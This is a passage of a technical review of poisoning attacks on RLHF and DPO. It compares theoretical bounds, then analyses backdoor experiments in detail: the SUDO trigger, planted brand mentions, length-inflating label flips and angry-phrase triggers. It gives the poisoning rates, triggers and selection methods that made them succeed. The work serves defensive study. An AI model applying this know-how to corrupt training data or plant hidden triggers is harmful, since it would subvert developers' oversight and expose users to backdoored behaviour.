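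The original interpretation has some merit. Penalizing the trained parameters is natural, and a developer who uses the same λ in both methods does get a DPO model that is harder to move. A real difference between the methods could also remain if the reward model and the policy use different features, because there may then be no choice of λ that makes the losses identical. But the theorem doesn't isolate such a difference.

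The penalty limits the effect of honest labels as well as false ones. Yang and colleagues add the same penalty to DPO as an optional defense. In their analysis, it reduces the effect of the flipped labels that remain after their other defenses, but it also introduces an error, because it keeps the model from fully learning what it would learn from clean data.

### A fixed share of false labels

Zhou and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. Their adversary inspects all n comparisons and sets the labels of up to a share α of them, without changing any text. They then bound the loss, meaning how much less true reward the trained policy earns on average than some better policy. Leaving out smaller terms, the bound for both methods has the form

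loss ≤ C · coverage factor · (√α + √(d/n)) / γ

where C is a constant, d is the number of features, and γ depends on how large the rewards can be. The coverage factor differs between the methods.

The √(d/n) term is the error from limited data, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The √α term remains, because the adversary's share of the comparisons stays the same however many the developer collects. √α is 0.07 at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 0.22 at 5%, so ten times as much poison only about triples this part of the bound.

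If the data satisfy a condition called uniform coverage, the corruption term is proportional to α instead. The condition requires the compared answers to vary by at least a minimum amount, ξ, in every direction of the feature space. Zhou and colleagues state the resulting loss bound only for RLHF, but the underlying parameter estimate also applies to DPO.

Without uniform coverage, an attacker can concentrate on a feature that rarely differs between the compared answers. Suppose that in 1% of comparisons, one answer recommends a particular company and the other does not, and that only these comparisons determine how the reward treats such recommendations. An attacker could then falsify half of the relevant labels by falsifying 0.5% of all labels, and all of them by falsifying 1%. More generally, if a feature differs in a share s of comparisons, an attacker who controls a share α of all labels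 can control up to α/s of the relevant ones. Uniform coverage limits this fraction by ruling out very small values of s.

The bounds are more useful for understanding how damage grows than for predicting its size. If the reward weights have length at most 3, no policy can lose more than 6 points. In that case 1/γ is about 22, so the corruption term is 1.6 points at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 4.9 at 5%, before multiplying by C and the coverage factor. Uniform coverage doesn't help much when there are many features, because with d features ξ cannot exceed 1/d. With 1,000 features and 0.5% poison, α/ξ is at least 5.

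These are also only upper bounds. The best lower bound that Zhou and colleagues cite is proportional to α, so some loss is unavoidable however much data the developer collects. It is not known whether poor coverage raises the unavoidable loss to the order of √α.

The result applies to undefended training because, without added privacy noise, the method that achieves these bounds is ordinary logistic regression with a limit on the size of the weights. If the developer corrects for known random flips, as a variant called rDPO does, the correction also magnifies the effect of any labels that an attacker falsifies after those flips.

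This analysis mostly does not cover backdoors, because the adversary cannot insert a trigger and the loss is an average over the prompts in the data. If 0.5% of those prompts contained a trigger, a model that lost the full 6 points on each of them would lose only 0.03 points on average.

### Coverage and pessimism

Zhou and colleagues measure coverage with a relative condition number. For each direction in the feature space, they divide how much a policy's answers differ from a baseline policy's by how much the answers in the data differ from each other. The condition number is the largest of these ratios, and its square root appears in the bound. In the example, a policy that recommends the company in every answer has a ratio of about 100 if the baseline never recommends it, which makes the bound ten times as large. A policy that changes only something the comparisons test thoroughly, such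 as politeness, has a ratio of about 1.

For RLHF, the data need to cover only the policy that the trained policy is judged against, while DPO's bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, which the data may cover far less well. Zhou and colleagues call this the key difference between the methods and cite earlier work showing that standard DPO cannot avoid this dependence on the worst-covered policy.

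But their version of RLHF has this advantage only because it uses pessimism. A pessimistic method considers all reward weights reasonably consistent with the data and judges each policy by the worst of them. Suppose that a poisoned reward model gives 1 point for politeness and 2 points for recommending the company, and that recommendations vary 100 times less than politeness in the data. The weight on recommendations is then ten times as uncertain, say ±3 points compared with ±0.3. Ordinary optimization uses the estimates as they are and pursues both rewards. A pessimistic method values politeness at 0.7 points and recommending the company at −1, so it barely changes how often the model recommends the company. The range of weights must be wide enough to allow for the false labels, so the developer needs an upper limit on α.

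Ordinary PPO pipelines don't do this. Their KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, whether or not the data cover the new answers. When Zhou and colleagues remove pessimism from their version of RLHF, the bound depends on the error in all the reward weights, so the method needs good data on every feature. Nika and colleagues also point out in their 2024 comparison of RLHF and DPO that poor coverage remains a problem for RLHF with a KL penalty.

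With shared linear features and exact optimization, PPO with a KL penalty reaches the same policy as DPO, so it must have the same weakness. With neural networks, the two policies could differ, because PPO computes its penalty on answers the policy generates, while DPO trains only on the answers in the data.

DPO can also be made pessimistic. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds on χPO, a variant of DPO whose implicit reward includes the probability ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) as well as its logarithm. Large departures from the reference model therefore require much larger differences in implicit reward. At β = 0.1, giving one answer a one-point lead in implicit reward takes about a 9-fold increase in its probability, compared with 22,000-fold in DPO, if the other answer's probability stays the same. This makes a few false labels less able to push the policy to extremes.

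SquareχPO also replaces the logarithmic loss with a bounded squared error. Under DPO's loss, a false label that the model contradicts by three points has almost twice as much influence on the update as it would if the model rated the two answers equally. Under the squared error, it has only about a third as much. Correct labels that the model strongly contradicts lose influence in the same way. The resulting bound again contains √α, but it requires coverage of only one policy and is not limited to linear models. It assumes a somewhat weaker adversary, who corrupts each label independently with probability α and cannot choose the most damaging ones. The result still suggests that the advantage in coverage comes from pessimism and does not require a separate reward model.

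Nika and colleagues found in 2024 that, with honest labels, the error from limited data is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF, where d_R is the number of features describing the reward. For DPO it is of order d_P/(βn), where d_P is the number describing the policy. A larger β reduces this error but also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and the best compromise gives an error of order √(d_P/n). If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward, DPO's error is about twice as large as RLHF's. Because this result assumes honest labels, it doesn't show that false labels do more harm to DPO.

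### Attacker's cost and learner's loss

The two papers on corrupted comparisons are compatible because they measure different things. Nika and colleagues measure how much data an attacker must add to steer the learner to a particular policy. Zhou and colleagues measure how much reward the learner can lose when the attacker controls a given share of the labels. A method that ignored every comparison and always returned the reference model would look perfectly robust by the first measure, because no attacker could steer it toward another policy. It could still do very badly by the second, because it would lose all the reward it could have gained from honest labels.

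An attack can also fail by one measure and succeed by the other. An attacker with too few comparisons to force the exact target might still move the policy halfway there and do serious damage. Another might reach the target but barely lower the average true reward, for example by planting a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Neither paper shows that basic DPO or basic RLHF is safer than the other. DPO's apparent advantage depends on a ridge penalty that standard DPO lacks, and RLHF's depends on a form of pessimism that ordinary PPO pipelines don't use.

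For these comparisons, both papers also assume linear rewards and log-linear policies, and that RLHF finds the exact best policy for its learned objective. Under these assumptions, an attacker who can set the reward weights also determines the policy. PPO instead learns from sampled answers, which may never include the harmful ones that a corrupted reward model prefers. If this happens often, attacking RLHF takes more corrupted comparisons than the theory predicts. The gap between Rando and Tramèr's thresholds of 0.5% and 5% arises during PPO, the stage that the two theoretical papers replace with an exact solution.

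## The experiment that followed poison through a reward model and PPO

Rando and Tramèr tested how much of a reward model's corruption reaches a policy trained on it with PPO. They measured the same attack on the reward model and again on the finished language model. They first posted the work in 2023 and published it at ICLR in 2024.

### The training pipeline

Rando and Tramèr used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, a family of open language models from Meta. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Starting from each fine-tuned model, they then trained both a reward model and a policy on the harmlessness data alone.

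To simulate a dishonest annotator, the researchers took a random subset of the harmlessness comparisons, added the trigger word SUDO to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels. They poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of the comparisons (212 to 4,253). They then ran PPO for one pass over the prompts, including those with the trigger. They used a 7B reward model to train every policy, whether 7B or 13B.

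### How far the trigger reversed the rankings

An unpoisoned 7B reward model ranked 73.1% of the test pairs correctly on ordinary prompts and 73.3% when the prompts ended in SUDO, so the word has no effect by itself. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, accuracy was 74.5% without SUDO and 42.5% with it. The drop from 75% to 44% in the paper's summary matches the average of the two model sizes.

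Because even a complete reversal would not bring accuracy to zero, the fall is easier to interpret as a share of the fall that a complete reversal would cause:

reversal = (accuracy without trigger − accuracy with trigger) / (2 × accuracy without trigger − 100%)

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, accuracy fell by 32 of a possible 49 points, a reversal of 65%. The table gives the accuracies that Rando and Tramèr measured and the reversal calculated from them.

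| Poisoning rate | 7B accuracy without trigger | 7B accuracy with trigger | 7B reversal | 13B accuracy with trigger | 13B reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 0% | 76.3% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 65% | 45.1% | 60% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 66% | 42.0% | 66% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 74% | 29.5% | 89% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 91% | 31.4% | 86% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 95% | 28.7% | 89% |
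| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 97% | 28.4% | 93% |

A very small amount of poison causes most of the reversal, and the rest comes mainly between 1% and 4%. The poison never reduces accuracy on ordinary prompts, so a developer's usual test would not detect it. The results show no consistent difference between the two model sizes. With about 2,200 test pairs, chance alone can shift an accuracy by about a percentage point, and separate training runs may differ by more.

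Rando and Tramèr also calculated a margin for each test pair, the harmless answer's score minus the harmful answer's, with and without the trigger. In an unpoisoned reward model, the two margins largely agree. As the poisoning rate rises, they become negatively correlated, so the more strongly the model favors the harmless answer without the trigger, the more strongly it tends to favor the harmful one with it. The model still distinguishes harmful from harmless answers when the trigger is present, but it increasingly rewards the harmful ones. Rando and Tramèr normalized the margins before plotting them, which hides their absolute size, and that size matters to PPO.

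Six other triggers, one of them a single character, gave similar results. The choice of which comparisons to poison seems to have mattered somewhat more, although Rando and Tramèr describe the results as comparable. One attack poisoned the comparisons in which a clean reward model scored the two answers furthest apart. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, this attack was weaker than random poisoning, with an accuracy of 49.1% on triggered prompts. At 3% it was stronger, with an accuracy of 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random poisoning. Poisoning only prompts about murder followed the same pattern, with accuracies of 54.4% at the lower rate and 30.2% at the higher one. If these differences are more than variation between training runs, selection may help an attacker only when enough of the data is poisoned.

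### What reached the policy

For the policies, Rando and Tramèr report the distribution of clean-reward scores on their 224 test prompts but no success rates. They conclude that the universal backdoor emerges at a poisoning rate of 5% for both model sizes and becomes more pronounced at 10%.

The policies' printed answers to eight random harmful prompts suggest a sharp transition between poisoning rates of 4% and 5%. At 4%, both policies refused or deflected all eight prompts when the trigger was present. At 5%, the 13B policy complied with all eight and the 7B policy with most of them. Both sizes changed at the same poisoning rate, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all the policies learned from 7B reward models. Any weakness in the reward models at 4% would have held back both policies.

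The sample answers also show changes that an average score can miss. At 10%, the 7B policy answered all eight untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis, and the 13B policy did so for seven. Empty answers are harmless, so the average score on ordinary prompts stayed about the same, but anyone reading the answers would have noticed the change. On triggered prompts, six of the 13B policy's eight answers at this rate agreed to the request, with words such as "Sure thing!", but gave no help. The larger effect at 10% therefore doesn't necessarily make the backdoor more useful to the attacker. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that PPO was brittle and that some runs produced very short or rambling answers, but they argue that this doesn't affect their main result because the policies learned to maximize the reward.

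Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, give average scores for the same pipeline at a much higher poisoning rate. They prepared five 7B policies, each backdoored with a different trigger, for a contest in which teams had to find the triggers. They poisoned 25% of the comparisons to be sure of strong backdoors. The policies' answers scored between 1.9 and 3.3 points on average without the trigger and between −5.1 and −12.1 with it, which gives clean-reward gaps of 7.6 to 14.9 points. Even a gap of 7.6 points corresponds to a preference of more than 99.9% for the answer to the untriggered prompt.

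The largest gap is almost twice the smallest, although the five policies differed only in their triggers and in whatever varies between runs. Similar differences could easily shift the boundary between 4% and 5%. Text other than the secret trigger also partly activated the harmful behavior. Random strings lowered one policy's average score from 2.8 to −0.5.

### What changed the threshold

Rando and Tramèr ran several variations on 7B policies at a poisoning rate of 3%, where the standard attack fails. The attack succeeded when they added a second pass through the prompts (epoch), and also with a single epoch when they poisoned only prompts about murder. The policy from the murder-only run gave harmful answers to most triggered prompts about murder but to few on other topics.

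Training the policy for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference. Rando and Tramèr had suspected that training for harmlessness alone might teach the policy to abstain. Their sample answers support this suspicion, since the unpoisoned 7B policy answered most of the harmful prompts with "Sorry, what?" A policy that relies on a stock reply rarely writes harmful answers, so a corrupted reward model has few to reward. But if this is what stopped the backdoor, adding helpfulness training did not make the replies varied enough.

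The successful variations show that the 5% limit for PPO is specific to one pass over poison spread across many topics. A developer who trains longer could end up with a backdoor from less poison, and an attacker who targets one topic also needs less.

### Where the breadth comes from

Rando and Tramèr attribute the backdoor's universality to PPO's ability to generalize. To test this, they trained 7B models on the same poisoned data using only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the preferred answers. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, where the PPO attack succeeds, they found no backdoor that carried over to unseen prompts and topics. In an online summary, they say more generally that RLHF can enable universal backdoors but supervised fine-tuning cannot.

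This comparison changes several things at once. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred answer, so the model never learns that a refusal was the worse choice. The fine-tuned models were also considerably less safe than those trained with PPO, even on clean data. If answers are already fairly harmful, a trigger can worsen them less, and that alone could make a gap in clean reward smaller.

Later evidence also contradicts the general statement, because it shows that a fine-tuned backdoor can work on new requests. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter model by supervised fine-tuning on only 50 poisoned examples, which included no requests from their benchmarks. The backdoor raised the success rate of harmful requests on those benchmarks from 13.9% to 67.4%. They counted a request as successful if any of eight sampled answers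 was harmful, which is a more lenient test than Rando and Tramèr's single greedy answer.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse when Guo and colleagues moved to different kinds of tasks, such as writing malicious code and carrying out harmful actions as an agent. With 200 poisoned examples, the success rate on these tasks was 38.9%, compared with 21.7% for the original model. Their own attack reached 81.9%. It targeted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, not a reward model, checks each answer, for example to a math problem. Reinforcement learning may therefore broaden a backdoor even without a reward model. However, the supervised attack used a single word as its trigger, while the reinforcement learning attack used a long set of instructions that already weakened refusals a little in the unpoisoned model.

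The murder experiment helps clarify what each stage of RLHF contributes. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the reward model's training data contained the trigger only in prompts about murder, yet its accuracy on the general test set with the trigger was 30.2%. If the reversal had affected only murder prompts, they would have had to make up about nine-tenths of the test set to lower accuracy that far. The reward model must therefore have applied the reversal to many topics that were not poisoned in its training data. But the policy's harmful behavior stayed mostly within the topic of murder, presumably because PPO training included no triggered prompts on other topics.

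This suggests that reward-model training and PPO play different roles from those Rando and Tramèr propose. Training the reward model broadens the poison's effect, since poison on one topic reverses the ranking on many. PPO passes on only part of this broader effect, but produces a universal backdoor if triggered prompts from many topics appear in its own training data. The complete pipeline can still give a broader backdoor than supervised fine-tuning, as Rando and Tramèr found, even if PPO narrows what the reward model has learned.

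### How much PPO filters out

The argument that PPO filters poison by raising the amount an attack needs rests on the tenfold difference between the reward model's threshold of 0.5% and the threshold of 5% after PPO. But at 0.5%, the trigger causes only 65% of the reversal it could. If we count a 7B reward model as corrupted only when the trigger causes at least 90% of the possible reversal, the reward model's threshold is 4% and PPO raises it only to 5%, so most of the tenfold difference disappears.

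An incomplete reversal can be too weak to make a policy harmful even when accuracy is below 50%. Suppose a reward model prefers the harmful answer in 57.5% of pairs by 0.1 points and the harmless answer in the other 42.5% by 1 point. Its accuracy is 42.5%, the same as the 7B model's at 0.5% poison. But harmless answers score about 0.37 points higher on average, so a policy that treats all triggered prompts alike would get the most reward by remaining harmless. Rando and Tramèr examined the margins because they accept that accuracy doesn't fully capture the attack's strength, but it's impossible to tell from normalized margins whether their reward models resembled this example.

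*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also found that accuracy alone is sometimes a poor predictor of how much a policy learns from a reward model. Across the reward models it compared, the policy's gain in reward after one epoch of policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes PPO) correlated strongly with the variance of the reward model's scores across the starting policy's answers. A policy would therefore learn little from a poisoned reward model that reversed many rankings but gave the answers similar scores.

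The poisoning rate determines both how confidently the reward model reverses its rankings and how many triggered prompts PPO trains on, from about 425 at 1% to 2,127 at 5%. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge both effects, but they conclude that the rate matters more than the total number of triggered prompts in training, because two epochs at 3% gave a weaker backdoor than one epoch at 5%.

That conclusion doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the poisoning rate affects the policy only through things such as the reward model's scores and the supply of prompts. The second epoch repeated the same 1,276 triggered prompts, whereas 5% poisoning supplied 2,127 distinct ones and also corrupted the reward model more thoroughly.

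The murder attack produced a working backdoor on its topic, while the random attack at 4% produced none. Yet the two reward models had almost the same accuracy on triggered prompts, 30.2% for the murder attack and 30.4% for the random one, and PPO saw fewer triggered prompts in the murder experiment, about 1,276 compared with 1,701. Neither the reward model's overall accuracy on triggered prompts nor the total number of those prompts can explain the different outcomes. A policy may need enough triggered prompts that resemble one another, so that what it learns from one carries over to the next. The reward model's preferences may also have been more strongly reversed on murder than its overall accuracy suggests.

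Guo and colleagues' results fit an explanation based on the number of prompts. In their experiments on verifiable rewards, changing the amount of clean data hardly affected the backdoor's strength when the number of poisoned prompts was fixed. They also tried Rando and Tramèr's attack with a reward model trained on 5% poisoned data. It produced the weakest backdoor of the three methods they compared, which they attribute to an insufficient signal for changing the policy. This comparison used only poisoned data, in sets of 50, 100 and 200 samples. A badly corrupted reward model may therefore have little effect if PPO trains on only a few hundred triggered prompts, even when no clean prompts dilute them. This evidence is tentative because it is unclear how these small sets relate to the 5% used for the reward model, which would be about 2,100 comparisons.

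### Borrowed answers and reused prompts

The reward models learned from answers written by Anthropic's models, but during PPO they scored answers written by LLaMA-2. Rando and Tramèr concede that an attack might behave differently if the developer collected comparisons from the policy itself, and that they couldn't choose prompts to suit the model under attack. The reversal in the table has the same limitation, because the test answers also come from Anthropic's models. A reward model that reliably reverses its rankings on those answers could do so less reliably on the short replies that the LLaMA-2 policies tended to write.

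In one set of experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, accuracy on the policy's own answers best predicted which reward models would improve the policy most. If the poison reversed Rando and Tramèr's reward models less on the policy's answers than on those in the comparison dataset, some of the resistance they attribute to PPO would come from this mismatch. A developer who regularly collects new comparisons from the current policy would remove the mismatch and might make the attack easier.

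Rando and Tramèr assume that PPO reuses the reward model's prompts, which they call crucial, and that nobody checks the labels for signs of an attack. Both assumptions help the attacker, so neither can explain why the attack needed a poisoning rate as high as 5%, but both limit the settings where that figure applies.

Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates poisoning because it already tolerates frequent disagreement between annotators. This doesn't fit their results, because they observed the resistance during PPO, which doesn't train on the labels. Only the reward model does, and 0.5% poison was enough to disrupt its rankings. Any tolerance during PPO would therefore have to be a tolerance of wrong scores from the reward model.

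### A later test at 1%

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried the SUDO trigger with PPO on two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. At a poisoning rate of 1%, both policies gave harmful answers to about 62% of violent prompts with the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, they did so for about 70%. These results seem to contradict a threshold of 5%.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent prompts and tested the backdoor only on those. They identified 8,578 violent prompts in the harmlessness data, so poisoning 1% of all comparisons meant poisoning about 5% of the violent ones. Their attack is therefore more like the one on murder prompts, which also succeeded at a poisoning rate below 5%, than like a universal backdoor.

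The trigger did not cause all of the harmful answers either. When the prompts ended in angry phrases that these policies had never seen in training, 42% to 44% of the answers were still harmful. If those phrases had no effect of their own, SUDO added only about 20 percentage points at 1% poison, and hardly more at 10%. Checking whether they had an effect would require the harm rate for violent prompts with nothing added, which Dutta and colleagues do not report. They give only a combined rate of 23% to 24% at 1% poison, for a test set in which 50 of the 200 prompts were violent and had no trigger. In principle, almost all the harmful answers could have come from those 50.

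### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher would have to vary the reward model's poisoning rate and the number of triggered PPO prompts independently to find out whether PPO filters out the poison or has too few triggered prompts to learn from. For instance, reward models trained with 1% and 5% poison could each be tested with 425 triggered prompts and again with 2,127. Rando and Tramèr report results only for 1% poison with 425 prompts and 5% poison with 2,127.

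If the reward model trained with 1% poison produced a backdoor when PPO had 2,127 triggered prompts, a shortage of prompts would explain the resistance at 1%. If the reward model trained with 5% poison produced one with only 425 triggered prompts, the strength of its scores would be the deciding factor. If neither did, a successful attack would need both the stronger scores and the larger number of prompts. It would also help to record how often the starting policy writes a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, and how much higher the reward model scores that answer than a refusal.

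## Other attacks on pipelines that use a reward model

Rando and Tramèr saw their attack lose effect during PPO, but not every attack on a reward model does. When the planted behavior needs no trigger, a small bias in the reward model can change the policy a great deal. In one study, the share of answers showing the planted behavior rose from about 10% before reinforcement learning to nearly 100% after it. But in the same experiments, some strongly biased reward models barely changed the policy, and the poisoning rate alone doesn't explain the difference.

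### Planting a favorable mention

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a language model mention a chosen name with a chosen sentiment, whatever the user asked. The names were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, Shell and "refugees". They added 2,000 comparisons (4.6%) to Anthropic's helpfulness data and 3,500 (1%) to a set of 349,000 comparisons based on Reddit votes, without changing the existing labels. Another language model wrote the planted answers by working the name into answers that people had preferred.

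The reward model and the policy were Google's FLAN-T5 models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The researchers used best-of-n training instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, the policy generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the policy on the highest-scoring answers.

The table averages the results over the six names. The second column shows how often a planted answer scored above the preferred answer it was based on, first with a clean reward model and then with the poisoned one. The other columns show how often the policy's answers mentioned the name with the intended sentiment.

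| Data and sentiment | Reward model favors planted answer | Before best-of-n | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, positive | 31% → 95% | 10% | 57% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Anthropic, negative | 14% → 80% | 1% | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| Reddit, positive | 62% → 91% | 19% | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| Reddit, negative | 67% → 89% | 6% | 11% | 12% | 13% |

The planted mentions became more common in 20 of the 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset, and less common in three, all negative mentions on the Reddit data. The poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary comparisons, at about 72%, so the usual test would not have detected the attack. However, anyone reading the answers would have noticed a model that praises Shell in reply to every question.

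The percentages for the policy may be somewhat too high. Baumgärtner and colleagues mostly describe them as counts of top-ranked answers. If the poisoned reward model ranked the answers, some of the mentions reflect how it ranked several samples. This selection alone could not cause the growth from round to round.

This attack had two advantages over a jailbreak backdoor trained with PPO. It needed no trigger, so the policy could earn reward for the planted behavior on every prompt, rather than only on prompts containing a trigger. Best-of-n sampling also made rare answers more likely to appear. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing a mention, 32 independent samples will include at least one mention on about 28% of prompts. If the reward model always picked an answer with a mention when one was available, about 28% of the next round's training data would contain one.

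### Longer answers from flipped labels

An attacker can have a large effect on the policy without best-of-n or added comparisons. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used PPO and only flipped labels. They wanted the model to keep refusing harmful requests but write longer answers, which cost more when customers pay by the token. They trained LLaMA-7B on about 330,000 safety comparisons with 5% of the labels, roughly 16,500, flipped.

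Every flip made the longer answer the preferred one. The random version of the attack chose at random from all comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer. The selected version used a safety filter to remove pairs that a clean reward model scored far apart, then flipped those with the largest difference in length. A backdoor version flipped only comparisons whose question contained the word "How". An annotator could do this without editing any prompts, and the trigger also appears naturally in the PPO prompts.

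| Flips | Reward model favors longer answer | Average answer, in tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42% → 46% | 63 → 74 | +16% |
| Selected | 42% → 50% | 63 → 86 | +36% |
| Selected, no safety filter | 42% → 52% | 63 → 116 | +84% |
| Random, "How" questions | 33% → 59% | 65 → 67 | +3% |
| Selected, "How" questions | 33% → 65% | 65 → 81 | +24% |

When the attack flipped selected preference labels and used no trigger, the poisoned reward model favored longer and shorter answers about equally often, yet the policy's answers became more than a third longer. The clean reward model had favored the shorter answer in 58% of pairs, so the poison mostly removed a penalty on length. Removing it was enough to lengthen the answers, probably because a policy's answers to any prompt already vary in length. PPO can reinforce the longer ones from the first step, but if the policy nearly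 always refuses, PPO can't reinforce a harmful answer until the policy happens to produce one.

PPO can also make a rare behavior common. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks, the frequency of these marks in the policy's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. They report no reward-model result for this attack.

Neither version of the length attack worked at a 1% poisoning rate, and the selected version needed about 3%. A longer PPO run made the attack stronger, as Rando and Tramèr also found. The poisoning rate needed to affect PPO seems somewhat lower for a change in style than for a universal jailbreak, but the two attacks also differ in their data, how they choose comparisons and what counts as success.

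### Biased reward models with little effect

The "How" experiments look more like Rando and Tramèr's. On questions with the trigger, random flips moved the reward model's preference by 26 percentage points but lengthened the policy's answers by only two tokens. On questions without the trigger, random flips moved the preference by less than five points and lengthened the answers by ten tokens.

A likely reason is that "how" questions made up less than a quarter of the policy's training data, and the reward model's preference had hardly changed for the other questions. A policy that tends to write answers of similar length to all questions would get conflicting signals and follow the more common one. A reward model only has to score answers to the two kinds of question differently, which seems easier to learn.

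Flipping selected preference labels on "How" questions made the policy's answers to them longer. On questions without the word, the reward model's preference for longer answers rose by less than one point, but the policy's answers still became 14% longer, so PPO broadened the effect. In Rando and Tramèr's attack on murder prompts, the reward model broadened the effect, but the policy's harmful behavior mostly stayed within the poisoned topic. Which stage broadens the effect evidently depends on the behavior. Wang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences in length may be chance.

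In other comparisons, the reward model's preference for length was also a poor predictor of how long the policy's answers would be. Dropping the safety filter changed that preference by 1.5 points but added 30 tokens to the average answer. Among reward models trained for one, two or three epochs, the one trained for one epoch had the strongest preference for length but produced the policy with the shortest answers.

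*Best-of-Venom* reports an even sharper contrast between two attacks that started from similar figures. For positive mentions of refugees in the Anthropic data, the reward model favored the planted answer 95% of the time, and the policy initially produced such mentions in 3.1% of answers. For positive mentions of Coca-Cola in the Reddit data, the figures were 94% and 3.2%. After three rounds, positive mentions appeared in 99.7% of answers for refugees and 6.1% for Coca-Cola.

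Part of the explanation may be that best-of-n is a harder test of the reward model than a pairwise comparison, because a planted answer has to beat all 31 alternatives at once. If those comparisons were independent, an answer with a 94% chance of winning each would win all of them only 15% of the time. They aren't independent, because an answer with a very high score beats most of the alternatives together, so the result depends on how large the planted answer's lead in score is. As with Rando and Tramèr's reward models, accuracy doesn't measure the size of that lead.

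### What the fine-tuning data contributes

Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the planted answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, because developers often reuse the preferred answers from their comparisons at that stage. The planted answers made up 2.3% of the Anthropic fine-tuning data and 5.1% of the Reddit data. The policy had therefore learned to write some of the planted content before the reward model scored anything.

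An attack counted as successful if the intended mentions increased and reached at least 10% after three rounds. All 12 attacks in which the fine-tuned policy initially produced the intended mention more than 5.3% of the time succeeded. The researchers conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model will probably succeed only if the clean policy already mentions the name that often. Their results suggest that this is too strict, because six other attacks succeeded from starting rates of 0.8% to 3.1%. In the Anthropic data, for instance, negative mentions of Planned Parenthood rose from 2.4% to 75%.

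To test the reward model's effect, they used a clean reward model to choose among answers from the poisoned policies. It chose few answers with the planted mentions after fine-tuning or after the first round, and chose them often only once most of the available answers contained them. They therefore recommend using separate sources for the fine-tuning data and the reward model's comparisons. The test only re-ranked finished answers, and the policies from later rounds had already trained on a poisoned reward model's choices, so it doesn't show what would happen if a clean reward model guided all three rounds.

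Wang and colleagues' attack worked even though they fine-tuned their policy on clean data. So an attacker does not need to poison the fine-tuning data when the policy already shows the behavior often enough for the reward model to select it. Poisoning that data probably matters more for answers that a clean policy would almost never write, such as a remark about Pfizer in reply to an unrelated question.

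### Angry phrases as a trigger

The attack that gives *GREAT* its name replaces a fixed trigger such as SUDO with many natural phrases that express anger. Dutta and colleagues wanted a model to help with violent requests whenever the user sounds angry, even if the user's wording never appeared in training. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they spread 100 phrases over the poisoned comparisons, so each phrase appeared about four times. At 10%, they used 2,000 phrases.

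They mainly attacked DPO but repeated the experiment with PPO on the same two models they used for their SUDO attack. With unseen angry phrases, the PPO policies gave harmful answers to 57% and 66% of violent requests at 1% poison, and to 69% and 75% at 10%. These rates are 15 to 26 percentage points higher than those of the SUDO policies on the same kind of phrases.

The same attack succeeded slightly more often with DPO, by 3 to 7 points on unseen phrases. Dutta and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO is easier to poison. The difference is much smaller than the tenfold gap in poisoning rates that other studies suggest, but the two needn't match, since those studies compare how much poisoned data an attack needs rather than how often it succeeds at a fixed poisoning rate.

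These experiments can't show whether PPO weakened the poison, because Dutta and colleagues don't report how strongly it affected their reward models. They also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data and don't report harm rates for the policies after fine-tuning but before PPO, so some or most of the backdoor could have formed before the reward model was used.

### What a reward model's score cannot show

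The lowest poisoning rates come from tests of the reward model. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped 0.3% of the labels used to train a LLaMA-7B safety reward model and reached a success rate of nearly 100%. In experiments on simulated control tasks and product recommendations, their best attacks often needed to flip between 1% and 10% of the labels.

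The attacker in this study wants to promote a few target answers by raising the probability that a target scores at least as high as another answer drawn at random. Flipping comparisons whose answers resemble the target is an effective way to do this. This goal is narrower than reversing the reward model's rankings on every topic, so it's not surprising that fewer labels are enough.

The policy may not generate the target answer even if the reward model scores it above a random answer. A specific answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about 1 in 10^30, so no practical amount of sampling would find it. The policy could still learn from similar answers that do appear, if the reward model raised their scores too. Those answers would have to outscore the policy's other likely answers by enough to outweigh the KL penalty, and these other answers may score far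 better than random ones.

Wu and colleagues also trained policies on their poisoned reward models and report a significant effect, so the attack does affect the policy to some extent. However, the near-complete success at 0.3% refers to the reward model's scores.

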